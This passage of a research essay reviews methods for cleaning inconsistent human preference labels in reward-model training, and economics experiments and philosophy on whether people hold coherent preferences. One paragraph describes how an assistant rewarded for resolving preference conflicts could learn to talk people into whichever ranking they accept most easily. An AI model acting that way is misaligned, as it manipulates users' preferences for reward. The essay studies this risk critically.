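The cutoff alone decides the order of B and C. With either cutoff, all six judgements for C over A disappear, including those of a person who preferred C because A contains a factual error. After cleaning with the 50% cutoff, the record's measured inconsistency is zero, although the cleaning changed 14 judgements and changing 10 would have been enough to produce a ranking.

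### Cleaning 40 million comparisons

The pipeline in *Skywork-Reward-V2* applies this procedure to 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources. It has two stages.

In the first stage, annotators check labels with the help of written guidelines, search engines and AI models. Language models then label similar pairs, using the human-checked ones as examples. The stage has eight rounds. Each round trains a reward model, finds the human-checked pairs that the model gets wrong, and fetches more pairs like them for labelling. Annotators fully checked fewer than 500,000 pairs.

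The second stage is automated. It uses the best reward model from the first stage and a "gold" reward model trained only on human-checked labels. A pair keeps its label if the gold model agrees with it and either the other reward model or a panel of language models does too. The whole process kept 26 million pairs and discarded 14 million. Adding discarded pairs with reversed labels to one experimental model's training data raised its average score on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6.

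The researchers expect cycles where two answers are nearly tied, where a task has several defensible answers, or where groups of annotators disagree. The second stage does not need to search for cycles, because labels that all agree with one model's scores cannot form one. The gold model's scores determine which comparison in a cycle is removed, whatever caused the cycle.

To check these decisions, the researchers drew random samples of kept and reversed pairs and asked people to judge them.

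| Reward model used to filter | Judges agreed with kept labels | Judges agreed with reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Two older models combined | 71% | 60% |
| Best first-stage model | 78% | 79% |
| Gold model | 84% | 88% |
| Best first-stage and gold models | 86% | 92% |

The choice of detector matters a lot because, with the older models, four in ten reversals would have replaced a label the judges thought was right.

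The 92% is agreement with new judges, and nothing in the description suggests that they gave the original labels. The researchers put all the pairs that people had originally labelled into the first stage, so the labels reversed in the second stage should mostly have come from AI models. The figure is good evidence that the pipeline corrects machine-made labels, but little evidence of what happens when a pipeline reverses a human annotator's label.

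The standard behind the gold model also leaves out many contested preferences. Annotators prioritised objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they could not decide. The researchers acknowledge that the set criteria annotators followed for each pair may not fully capture minority preferences. When people relabelled the human-checked pairs without AI tools, they matched the existing labels on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones. On a subjective question, a reversal that one judge approves could easily contradict another person's considered view.

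Reversing labels made little difference unless people had guided the cleaning. In a smaller experiment, after eight rounds, a reward model trained on the original data scored 72.2. Filtering raised the score to 79.0, and adding reversed labels raised it to 83.0. Without human-checked examples, filtering reached 74.2 and reversal added 0.3. The researchers did not check the reversed labels thoroughly and warn that some may be wrong. They also removed conflicts because, in early tests, mixing pairs with opposite preferences tended to make reward models learn superficial features, such as text formatting.

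### When reversed labels become the right answers

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) aims to reduce the cost of annotation through reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback. A language model labels every pair, and a reward model trained on those labels identifies the ones most likely to be wrong. The method reverses some of these labels automatically and sends others to human annotators.

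To test it, the researchers needed human labels to compare against. They used HH-RLHF, which has 161,000 training comparisons of chatbot replies, and TL;DR, which has 93,000 comparisons of summaries. They believed both contained many annotation errors, so they trained a reward model on all the original labels and reversed every label it disagreed with. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR, nearly 60,000 in total.

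They then trained language models on both versions and measured how often each one's answers beat those of a model without preference training.

| Labels used for training | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| After reversals | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the reversals corrected more labels than they made wrong. The gain on HH-RLHF is too large to be sampling error in a test of 4,000 prompts, but the gain on TL;DR could be. The judge was also an AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the researchers asked for the ranking that most people would give. A model can do better on that test because its training data contain fewer labelling mistakes or fewer minority preferences.

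HH-RLHF gives reason to suspect the second explanation, because it combines judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. A single reward model trained on both will give the rejected response a higher score in many pairs that annotators labelled correctly under the instructions they were given. Reversing those labels makes the data easier to fit and closer to the preferences of a judge who applies one combined standard, but the labels then no longer record what the annotators judged.

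The reversed labels then served as the ground truth for every other experiment, including the main result. With only 6% of the human annotations for HH-RLHF, the method produced a reward model with 89.6% accuracy on test data. This accuracy measures agreement with human labels after another reward model had edited them. If the same 25% of labels were reversed in the test data, the model would agree with the original labels on between 64.6% and 85.4% of pairs. The upper limit (75 + 10.4) assumes that all of the 10.4% of edited labels it disagrees with had been reversed, and the lower limit (75 − 10.4) assumes that none had.

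A reward model can therefore reach 89.6% accuracy while contradicting more than a third of the annotators' own judgements. The editing also removed the labels that are hardest for a reward model to predict, which makes high accuracy easier to reach. The experiment can show that the method reproduces the edited labels with few resources, but not that the editing was faithful to the people who supplied the originals.

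### Estimating the chance that a label is flipped

Some newer methods avoid a separate cleaning step. They estimate how likely each label is to be wrong while the language model trains, and adjust its influence accordingly. In Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, a different team describes such a method, called FA-DPO. It assumes that a person first forms a preference, which follows the Bradley–Terry formula, and that an outside cause such as a distraction or deliberate tampering may then reverse the label. If p is the probability that the person truly prefers the recorded winner and ε is the probability of a flip, the probability of the recorded label is

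(1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p).

The method estimates ε for each pair from the length of the answers, how predictable their text is to the language model, and the gap between their scores. When ε is zero, training proceeds as usual. When it is one half, the pair has no effect, and above one half the method trains towards the opposite preference.

The same record can fit opposite preferences under this formula. Draft C beat A in 60% of comparisons. We would expect that result from someone who prefers C with a probability of 90% and has 37.5% of their labels flipped, but also from someone who prefers A with a probability of 90% and has 62.5% flipped. We cannot tell these cases apart from vote counts, so the answer depends on whether the chosen features predict mistakes.

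The team tested FA-DPO by flipping some labels, so they knew the correct ones. The table shows how often a small language model, Pythia-1B, favoured the better answer in unaltered test data. "Ordinary training" means direct preference optimisation (DPO).

| Labels flipped | UltraFeedback, ordinary | UltraFeedback, FA-DPO | HH_Golden, ordinary | HH_Golden, FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 73.1% | 98.9% | 99.6% |
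| 20% | 58.6% | 69.8% | 83.5% | 98.1% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 70.8% | 58.6% | 98.8% |

FA-DPO loses little performance even when 40% of the labels are wrong, but the flipped labels followed a pattern that suits the method. The researchers generated the flips with a logistic formula based on features of each pair, the same kind of formula that FA-DPO uses to estimate ε. They made the task harder by giving the method only the length-based features. However, they also removed the closest calls from UltraFeedback before adding flips, which left 42,400 of 61,100 training pairs. Real annotators are probably most inconsistent on close calls, and their errors may not depend on length.

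Besides correct and flipped labels, *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) allows for ties, where neither answer deserves a strong preference. It measures how strongly the model being trained favours the recorded winner and compares this with the recent average. A result well above average counts as evidence that the label is correct, one well below average as evidence of a flip, and one close to average as evidence of a tie. The method uses this evidence to mix training towards the label, against it, and towards a smaller gap between the answers. It relies on ordinary training until the model's own preferences become informative.

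Allowing for ties is an improvement for people who waver. A person who is indifferent between two drafts has not made a mistake, and reversing their label would be as misleading as trusting it. But the average is a questionable threshold for detecting flipped labels. Suppose the model scores the recorded winner 2 points higher on average, with a standard deviation of 1. If the gap for some pair is only 0.5, it is 1.5 standard deviations below average, and the method treats this as evidence of a flip even though the model still scores the recorded winner higher.

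Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, PLC-DPO beat ordinary DPO in 60.5% of comparisons on average, against 55.5% for the next-best method. With the smallest model, however, it won only 42.5% of comparisons on one benchmark and 45.8% on another, so correcting labels sometimes did worse than leaving them alone. Cho and colleagues also report that PLC-DPO can distinguish flipped labels from weak preferences in tests with artificial flips and ties.

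Artificial flips show whether a method can recover a label that researchers have changed, but not whether a label that looks like an artificial flip is wrong. If someone prefers C to A for accuracy and B to C for style, neither label has been flipped, yet both methods would have to treat the conflict as flips or ties. Both methods also take their evidence largely from the model they are training, so they have no independent evidence of what the annotator meant.

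### Four kinds of answer

In a 2026 position paper, Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of answer that a label can represent, and argue that developers should find out which kind they have before deciding what to do with the label.

| Kind of answer | Information about the person's values | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no real preference | None | Exclude it or give it less weight |
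| Constructed preference: the person forms it on the spot | Weak | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
| Measurement artefact: the person misreads or misunderstands the task | None | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference, which may still be unsettled | Strong | Train on it and preserve differences between people |

The list does not include reversal. If an annotator had no preference about a greeting, the opposite label would be just as empty.

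The researchers classified 44 PRISM conflicts. They attributed all 18 conflicts over greetings and other routine exchanges to non-attitudes, along with 7 of the 8 over factual questions. They attributed none of the other 18 to non-attitudes, and these concerned opinions, values or requests for a piece of work. The classifications follow the subject partly because the researchers considered it when they classified each conflict. The pattern still suggests that an easy first step would be to stop asking people for fine-grained ratings of greetings.

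The researchers also examined what inconsistency does to a group's verdict. For this they used the harm ratings, from 0 to 100, that 100 annotators gave in PluriHarms. Three language models sorted the prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and the researchers kept only the themes on which all three agreed. For each annotator and each theme with at least five ratings, they calculated

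inconsistency = variance of the ratings within the theme / average variance of equally many of the annotator's ratings chosen at random.

A value well below 1 means that the annotator rates prompts on the same theme similarly. A value near 1 means that their ratings vary about as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts.

The abstract reports that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators changes the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by 13.2 points. In the detailed results, however, 13.2 points is the gap between the more consistent half of the annotators and the less consistent half, with the more consistent half rating prompts as more harmful. If both halves gave the same number of ratings, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only half that gap, about 6.6 points.

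The verdicts come from a simulation that repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and judged the prompt harmful if most of their ratings were above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the consistent half changed 17 verdicts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed 11. The appendix does not give the total number of prompts, so readers can't check these counts against the 18.6%. The "highly inconsistent" group is half the panel, so it includes far more than a few careless annotators.

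### Removing noise or removing a point of view

Ghafouri and colleagues found a strong negative correlation (−0.65) between an annotator's inconsistency and their average harm rating. They conclude that inconsistency is biased towards permissive judgements. Filtering inconsistent feedback could remove noise or a different view of harm, depending on what causes the correlation.

Their measure can penalise a person who never contradicts themselves. Suppose two people rate ten prompts, five on one dangerous theme and five harmless ones. Both give the harmless prompts 10. The first gives all five dangerous prompts 90, while the second gives 90 to the two worst and 10 to the three milder ones.

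| | Mean rating | Inconsistency on the dangerous theme |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 50 | 0 |
| Second person | 26 | About 1.7 |

Both would give the same ratings if asked again. The second person draws a distinction within the theme that the first does not. Yet the second person's judgements score as less consistent than random groupings on this measure, and a filter would remove that person, who is the more permissive of the two. If many annotators resemble the second person, filtering makes the feedback stricter by excluding a coherent view.

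Noise could produce the same correlation. Someone who picks numbers at random averages about 50. If careful annotators average 70, the random annotator looks 20 points more permissive without holding permissive views. If noise is the cause, filtering would bring the mean closer to what the annotators think.

The other evidence is inconclusive. Annotators' demographics, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in how inconsistent they were, so filtering probably would not remove one recognisable social group. But people within the same group can still disagree about where harm begins. The researchers also say that inconsistencies persisted among annotators who passed attention checks, which suggests that carelessness is not the whole explanation.

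Ratings of harmless prompts can partly distinguish random answers from permissive ones, because random answers would push the ratings up towards 50, while a permissive annotator would keep them low. Asking the same question twice would be a stronger test, since the second person in the example would repeat their answers and the random one would not. The inconsistency measure uses single ratings of different prompts, so it cannot make this comparison. The researchers leave open whether filtering by this measure would improve a reward model.

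### Asking the people who gave the labels

To measure how far a cleaning pipeline drifts from the person, researchers would have to go back to the original annotators. A suitable test could work like this:

1. Take a random sample of the labels that the pipeline reversed and a similar sample of those it kept.
2. Ask each annotator the same questions again without showing their earlier answers. If they repeat a label that the pipeline reversed, it was probably not a slip.
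3. Show them the judgements that conflict and ask which they want to give up, if any. They should be able to say that two answers are equally good or that their preference depends on the purpose.

The kept labels are necessary because some people will withdraw almost any answer when a researcher questions it. If annotators gave up 60% of the reversed labels but also 50% of the kept ones, the pipeline would be poor at finding real mistakes. Repeating the question also matters, but it cannot replace the third step, because someone may give the same two conflicting answers every time and still want to change one after seeing the conflict.

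A sample of 400 reversed labels would be enough to estimate the share that annotators endorse to within about five percentage points. Checking 800 labels, both reversed and kept, would cost $80 to $560 at the 10 to 70 cents per pair that the *Skywork-Reward-V2* project paid, though explaining each conflict would take longer than an ordinary comparison.

Reaching the same people is harder, so developers would need to plan for it when they collect the data. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's questions, with at least 20 others in between. They estimate that 500 repeats would add $250 to a $5,000 project. For more demanding work, they suggest asking people to redo 20% to 30% of the questions after a week or two.

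The Skywork project and the RLTHF experiments both reversed labels, but neither reports asking the original annotators about them. The PRISM data come closer to such a check because they contain repeated ratings of the same reply by the same person. But the researchers classified the conflicting ratings without asking the annotators which score they stood by.

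## What people change when shown their own inconsistencies

Economists have shown people their own conflicting choices and asked what, if anything, they want to change, which the label-cleaning projects did not do. When people revise their choices or principles after seeing that they conflict, it is called reconciliation. The experiments use gambles and imaginary investments instead of chatbot replies, but they come closest to measuring which repair a person would endorse.

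### Letting people drop the rule or change the choice

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, in three stages:

1. **Rules.** Participants saw 18 rules, drawn with coloured circles that stood for unknown lotteries. Six were standard axioms. Under the transitivity rule, for example, anyone who picked A over B and B over C would automatically get A over C. For each rule, participants decided whether to let it choose for them or to choose for themselves.
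2. **Lotteries.** They answered 33 questions about lotteries with prizes of up to $30. The researchers had picked the questions to provoke violations.
3. **Reconciliation.** Whenever someone's lottery choices broke a rule they had accepted, the screen showed the two side by side. The person could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave the conflict alone.

One randomly selected decision determined each person's payment, and it could come from any stage, so accepting a rule had consequences.

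| Axiom | Accepted the rule | Conflicts | Kept both | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives: an option picked from three is also picked from two | 83% | 63 | 19% | 2% | 78% |
| Stochastic dominance: a lottery with better chances of beating every amount is preferred | 90% | 194 | 49% | 21% | 29% |
| Transitivity | 83% | 41 | 17% | 5% | 66% |
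| Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one leaves the preference unchanged | 83% | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% |
| Branch independence: swapping one shared part of two lotteries for another leaves the preference unchanged | 82% | 22 | 41% | 0% | 55% |
| Consistency: the same question gets the same answer | 85% | 52 | 13% | 0% | 79% |
| All six | about 85% | 468 | 37% | 13% | 47% |

In the remaining 3% of conflicts, people changed both or made new choices that still broke the rule. People who accepted a rule were not more likely to follow it. They broke it 30% of the time, while those who declined it broke it 24% of the time.

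Stochastic dominance accounts for 194 of the 468 conflicts, so it has a large effect on the totals. When each axiom is weighted equally, people changed their choices in 57% of conflicts and dropped the rule in 7%.

Participants might have accepted the axioms only because an experimenter presented them. To check, Nielsen and Rehbeck included six control axioms, each reversing the conclusion of a real one. Under the control for transitivity, anyone who preferred A to B and B to C would choose C over A. On average, only 11% of participants accepted a given control. When participants' choices conflicted with a control they had accepted, they dropped the control in 35% of cases and changed their choices to match it in 20%.

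Transitivity matters most for the repairs in earlier sections, but there is less evidence on it than the table suggests. Nielsen and Rehbeck's online appendix lists the 41 transitivity conflicts by question. In 32 of them, people chose between the same lottery and sure amounts rising from $14 to $16.50, and broke the rule by switching back and forth between the two. Only nine were cycles among three lotteries. People changed their choices in five of these, dropped the rule in two and left two as they were.

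### Results for each axiom separately

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the same data. They compared each axiom with its own control and stopped people with many violations from counting more than others. People changed their choices significantly more often for the real axiom than for its control only with irrelevant alternatives and transitivity.

For the other four axioms, the data do not show that the axiom itself persuaded people. The evidence is clearest for independence, which Nielsen and Rehbeck also tested in an online experiment with 500 participants. Participants changed their choices to fit independence in 31% of conflicts, and to fit its opposite in 31%. Those with below-average scores on a test of reflective thinking changed their choices to fit independence about twice as often as they dropped it (36% against 17%). Those with above-average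 scores did each about equally often.

Finding no difference between an axiom and its control is weaker evidence for some axioms than for others. People corrected 79% of their violations of consistency, but so few accepted its control that there were only seven conflicts to compare. The difference found for transitivity could come partly from the type of question, because Nielsen and Rehbeck never applied its control to the series of sure amounts.

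Bayle and colleagues then ran an online experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 people in the United States. The average participant who had accepted and broken the axiom corrected 21% of their violations by changing lottery choices, compared with 7% for the control. By the same measure, the figures in the original laboratory experiment were 71% and 17%. The effect also appeared online but was much smaller, and people left most of their violations uncorrected. Inattention may explain some of the drop, since 51% of the online participants accepted the control.

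Bayle and colleagues suggest that people have trouble recognising violations of the more complex axioms, even when shown the rule, and that people who violate independence may reject it. A clearer explanation would help someone who had missed the conflict, but a system would have no error to correct if the person rejects the axiom.

### Mistakes and deliberate violations

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed the design so that people could more easily see reasons to reject an axiom. They left out the control axioms, which may have made the real ones look good by contrast, and called the rules "choice assistants". They also showed what both lotteries would pay in each possible case:

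| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries give a 20% chance of €30, but Lottery 1 gives a 62% chance of at least €9 and Lottery 2 only 58%, so stochastic dominance requires choosing Lottery 1. Someone who would hate to get nothing from Lottery 1 in the last case, when Lottery 2 would have paid €30, might still choose Lottery 2 and stand by it.

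The 237 participants in Bonn could revise everything, including choices that broke no rule and choices related to axioms they had never accepted. The researchers called a violation a mistake if the person ended up accepting the axiom and following it, and deliberate if the person ended up rejecting the axiom and still breaking it. About 70% of the violations that fit either description were deliberate.

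| Axiom | Accepted at first | Deliberate share, everyone | Deliberate share, those who accepted at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic dominance | 83% | 45% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 68% | 73% | 43% |
| Consistency | 54% | 75% | 45% |
| Branch independence | 40% | 91% | 63% |

(Consistency here means treating two lotteries alike if they have the same prizes and probabilities but pay out in different cases.)

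Much of the disagreement with Nielsen and Rehbeck is about whom to count, as the last column shows. Their reconciliation stage covered only people who had accepted the axiom, and restricting the Bonn data in the same way lowers the deliberate share by about 30 percentage points for every axiom. An automatic repair applies to everyone, so the wider group is the relevant one. The result also held when 112 more participants saw the plainer format from the original experiment. Between 71% and 87% of their clear violations of the last three axioms were deliberate, and nobody violated stochastic dominance.

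However, the classification makes it easy for a violation to count as deliberate. It counts as deliberate if someone declined an axiom, broke it and then clicked through the last stage without changing anything, but as a mistake only if the person corrects it. Some of the "deliberate" violations may therefore reflect tiredness. Inertia cannot explain them all, because in 29% of them the person had changed their mind about the axiom.

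People in the original experiment may also have left conflicts unresolved because they were tired. They left 31% unresolved the first time they faced a conflict over a given axiom and 40% the last time, a difference that could be due to chance. In a version where declining a rule cost $1, people accepted more rules and had more conflicts to review, and the share left unresolved rose from 33% to 65%.

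### Reconsidering investments and risk

People can also reconcile their choices without seeing an axiom. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 Cornell students to choose between imaginary retirement investments. They presented the same decision in several forms, for example as a two-step gamble and as a single gamble with the same overall odds. If a student's answers differed, the researchers showed both on screen and asked whether it made sense to choose the same way or differently. If the answers formed a cycle, students could rank the options or tick a box to decline.

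Of these students, 237 returned two to four weeks later and went through the procedure again. Between their first answers and their last, inconsistencies between forms fell from 22.4% of those possible to 8.4%, and cycles fell from 38.1% to 5.3%. The exception was an axiom requiring that a safe investment someone has already turned down should not affect their later choices. Students violated it 13.9% of the time at the start and 14.2% at the end.

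Benjamin and colleagues tested whether people's willingness to take risks changes once they have removed their inconsistencies. Their model assumes that each person has a fixed level of risk aversion within each stage and makes random errors around it. The variance of the errors fell by about 70%, while average risk aversion showed no systematic change. Yet when students revised a choice, they tended to move towards the riskier option. Both results make sense if most students preferred the riskier investments all along and had picked some safe ones by mistake. The estimates of average risk aversion are imprecise, though, and the model assumes that everyone's true preferences obey expected utility theory.

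When asked why they had revised a choice, 46% of the students said they had made a mistake, but 38% said that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. For the second group, the revised answer may be a new preference, in which case an AI repairing their original choices could not have recovered it.

### What an automatic repair would get wrong

Reward models always enforce transitivity, but some people keep their choices and drop the axiom when given the option. We can use Nielsen and Rehbeck's figures to estimate how often always enforcing an axiom would go against the person. Let d be the share of conflicts between choices and an axiom in which people drop the axiom, and k the share in which they keep both. Enforcement goes against the person in at least d of the conflicts, and in d + k if everyone who kept both would stand by their choices.

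| Axiom | At least | With all unresolved conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 5% | 22% |
| Independence | 16% | 63% |
| Stochastic dominance | 21% | 70% |
| All six | 13% | 50% |

Even these upper figures may be too low. People who changed their choices to fit the axiom decided which choice to change. A repair that enforced transitivity by changing a different one would produce a coherent ranking that the person did not want.

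The Bonn results are much less favourable to enforcement. In the clear cases there, a system that corrected every violation of transitivity would have overruled a deliberate choice 73% of the time. But leaving every conflict alone would also be a poor policy, since people in the original experiment wanted to change their choices in nearly half of the conflicts. The estimates vary too much between experiments for a developer to rely on any one of them. They also come from lotteries that researchers selected to produce violations, and nobody knows how well the estimates apply to judgements of written answers.

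Some people will not settle on any ranking. Benjamin and colleagues let students who returned for the second session rank the options in 591 cycles. The students left 160 unranked, whereas an automatic repair would have ranked them all. The most common reason, at 46%, was not knowing which option they preferred. Only 15% of the refusals came from students who found the options equally good, so recording a tie would misrepresent most refusals.

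### Whether people make the smallest change

Most of the conflicts in these experiments can't show whether people reconcile their choices by overturning as few judgements as possible, as fewest-reversals repair does. When someone answers two forms of the same question differently, changing either answer resolves the conflict with one reversal, so the rule doesn't determine which answer to change.

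Cycles are a better test. With a cycle of three options, a person who picked a ranking at random would make the smallest change half the time, so the share of people who make it would have to be well above 50% to support the rule.

None of these studies reports that share. Nielsen and Rehbeck say they did not design their experiment to compare original and revised lottery choices in detail. Benjamin and colleagues had students rank the options in 431 cycles, but they do not report how many of the original comparisons each ranking reversed. Someone with access to the students' individual answers could calculate the share.

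Some indirect evidence suggests that people don't resolve their inconsistencies at random. The students' revisions leaned towards risky options over safe ones, which a rule that only counts changes gives no reason to expect. Benjamin and colleagues had expected people to revise towards the answers they gave when the question took its simplest form, but found no sign of it. A developer therefore could not have predicted the students' revisions by relying on their answers to whichever version of the question looked clearest.

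### How the question influences the answer

The main objection to all these experiments is that people may revise their choices because someone has just pointed out a conflict. Each design addresses part of this problem.

The control axioms test whether people will follow any rule an experimenter offers. But Benjamin and colleagues point out that a real axiom can appeal to people because it is simple, while nothing on the screen reminds them why they might want to break it. Control axioms do not remove this bias, because hardly anyone has a reason to want to follow them.

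As a different check, Benjamin and colleagues also asked students to reconsider pairs of answers that already agreed. Students changed only 1.9% of these, compared with 46.0% of the conflicting ones, so being asked to reconsider was not enough to make them revise. Pointing out the conflict on screen may still have influenced them. The researchers regret writing that a student chose one option in one question "but" the other in another, because the word hints at an error. Students' answers matched across the two sessions 68.1% of the time before revision and 72.2% after it. This small improvement suggests that they were moving towards something more stable than a wish to please.

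An older method gives people arguments instead of rules. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky had 29 people read arguments about the sure-thing principle, a version of the independence axiom that the Allais choices violate, and found that violations persisted afterward. Bayle and colleagues report that two much larger recent studies found the same.

In the first of those studies, 147 people made a pair of Allais-type choices for real money. Each then read an argument for the opposite of what they had done and chose again.

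| First choices | People | Argument they read | Switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the principle | 87 | For breaking it | 33 (38%) |
| Broke the principle | 60 | For following it | 32 (53%) |

About 41% of people broke the principle before reading an argument and about 41% broke it afterwards, but 65 people (44%) changed sides. Some arguments were more persuasive than others, so people were not simply obeying whatever they read. Some would probably have switched anyway, but no group chose again without an argument, so we can't tell how many. Still, showing every participant the same argument could have produced a clear movement towards the principle or away from it, depending on the argument.

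An AI system that helps people resolve their contradictions would, like the experimenter, choose which conflicts to show and how to describe them. Suppose someone is undecided about the cycle among drafts A, B and C. An assistant could point out that A contains a factual error and ask whether C should come first. It could instead describe the 6-to-4 result for C over A as close and ask whether to ignore it. The same person might agree to either suggestion, which would produce the ranking C, A, B in the first case and A, B, C in the second.

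Training could make this worse. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that methods that assume fixed preferences can reward a system for changing what people want. An assistant rewarded for resolving conflicts between a person's preferences, for instance, would score well by talking people into whichever ranking they accept most easily. The paper also compares eight definitions of alignment that allow for changing preferences, and finds that each either permits unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious.

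Developers can measure some of this influence by randomly varying the wording and arguments that people see. If the final ranking depends on the wording, the assistant caused the difference.

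## Whether a coherent preference exists to be recovered

An AI's drift from a person's preferences can't be measured unless there is a coherent preference that the person would endorse. Economists have argued over whether such a preference exists, because they often judge policies by how well they satisfy people's preferences, and people's choices conflict. Many economists treat the conflicts as mistakes and try to work out what each person would have chosen without them. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification and defends it.

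### The case against a hidden rational agent

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that purification assumes a rational agent trapped inside each person's psychology. They begin with an experiment in which some students received a coffee mug and named a price for selling it back, while others chose between a mug and various sums of money. Everyone would leave with either a mug or money, yet the median valuations were $7.12 for sellers and $3.12 for choosers. Already owning the mug seems a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much, but this doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

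Some mistakes are clearer, such as picking the more expensive tariff when two suppliers sell the same energy, because price is a standard independent of the person's own judgment. The three drafts fall between these cases. Anyone can check whether draft A contains a factual error, but no outside standard determines how much accuracy matters compared with style.

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein define people's true preferences as those they would act on with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues test this definition on Joe, a hypothetical customer who picks whichever of cake and fruit the cafeteria displays more prominently. They compare him with SuperReasoner, who meets all four conditions but otherwise feels as Joe does. SuperReasoner knows exactly how each food would affect his health and how much he would enjoy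 it, but he may still have no way to calculate how much enjoyment a given gain in health is worth. If reasoning doesn't settle the choice, he makes no reasoning error by taking whichever food is displayed more prominently.

Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, finds a gap in the last step. A rational person might settle the matter arbitrarily and then stick to the decision, perhaps to avoid exploitation. This would keep SuperReasoner consistent, but it wouldn't help anyone recover Joe's preference, because an imaginary person's arbitrary decision is no evidence of what Joe wants.

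Infante and colleagues also criticize a statistical method for doctors who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and have only the patient's inconsistent survey answers. The method first fits a model in which people give distorted weights to probabilities, then replaces those weights with the true probabilities and chooses by expected utility. Infante and colleagues question whether the distorted weights reflect a mistake. People who make the Allais choices know the probabilities, because the experimenter has just told them, but the difference between certainty and a 99% chance feels larger to them than the difference between 11% and 10%.

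They accept the same calculation when its purpose is "regularisation", which means tidying data to fit a model that someone needs to use. A model of unemployment might give every worker one home address, even though some workers have two and others have none. A reward model is easiest to defend this way, because training needs a single score. But a developer who relies on this defence can't also claim to have recovered what the person really wanted.

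### Hausman's reply and the two Joes

Hausman agrees that people have no inner rational agent, but denies that purification needs one. Suppose Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his sugar binges. Hausman thinks these facts are enough to show that Joe would prefer fruit if he were free of error.

*'On the Econ within'* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) answers that Joe also values small pleasures and spontaneity. He regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but in the cafeteria he might equally regret having brought too little money to buy it. Asking Joe which of these is his true self doesn't help if his answer also depends on where he is.

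The reply shows that regret in one setting is weak evidence, but not that regret is always evenly balanced, and the cafeteria regret is only imagined. If Joe regretted cake on nearly every occasion, including when hungry, and almost never regretted fruit, Hausman's inference would be reasonable. Researchers could test this by asking the same person in several settings. For the drafts, they could ask about the conflict once while the person is checking facts and again while they are polishing the prose.

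Infante and colleagues also object that true preferences explain nothing. Attention accounts for Joe's choice of cake and his choice of fruit equally well, so calling one of them an error adds nothing to the psychological explanation. This objection counts against the idea of a hidden agent that produces choices, but it is weaker against true preferences as a standard for judging them. A standard doesn't have to cause what it judges, just as the rules of arithmetic can show that a sum is wrong without having caused it.

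### Coherence without an inner agent

A later defence of purification takes this route, using structural rationality, an idea associated with John Broome that concerns how a person's attitudes fit together, regardless of how they arose. The purified preferences are those of an imaginary version of the person whose beliefs, intentions and preferences all fit together, but who otherwise differs as little as possible from the real one. No part of the real person has to hold these preferences already.

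This definition is itself a minimal-change repair, applied to the whole mind instead of a set of comparisons. If it is right, the nearest coherent preference is by definition what the person wants, provided the calculation includes everything relevant. The thirty judgements leave out some of what is relevant, such as how much the person cares about accuracy.

The definition also has the problem of ties. Joe intends to stay healthy, believes this requires choosing fruit, and intends to choose cake. He could become coherent with a single change, by giving up either intention. The defence breaks such ties with general knowledge about what is good for people, such as the value of health. That may be sensible for a cafeteria, but the deciding evidence then doesn't come from Joe. There may be no such evidence for choosing between drafts that differ in tone.

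Thoma identifies a more general dilemma. If purified preferences are supposed to be real mental states, it is implausible that everyone who chooses inconsistently has them. If they are hypothetical, they may not be the person's own. For example, a curious person might never want to read again if they knew everything, but we can't infer from this whether they want a book today.

Her solution is to start from desires about features of the options, such as taste, cost and healthiness. People build preferences from these desires when they have to choose, and they can make mistakes. A vegetarian with a sweet tooth who avoids mince pies, wrongly thinking they contain meat, has chosen badly by their own standards. But desires are often too vague to rank a tasty, healthy, expensive snack against a tasty, cheap, unhealthy one. On this account, a repair can go against what a person wants even if the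 person has no complete ranking for it to recover.

### Why behaviour cannot show which choice was the mistake

Even if a coherent preference exists, an AI may be unable to find it. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that behaviour alone is not enough to identify an irrational agent's preferences, even with a rule that favours simple explanations.

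They split an explanation of behaviour into a reward R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and includes any biases. The explanation fits if p(R) equals the observed policy π, a full description of what the person does in every situation. Many pairs fit:

- The person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what π describes.
- The person is perfectly anti-rational and wants the reverse.
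- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces π whatever the reward.

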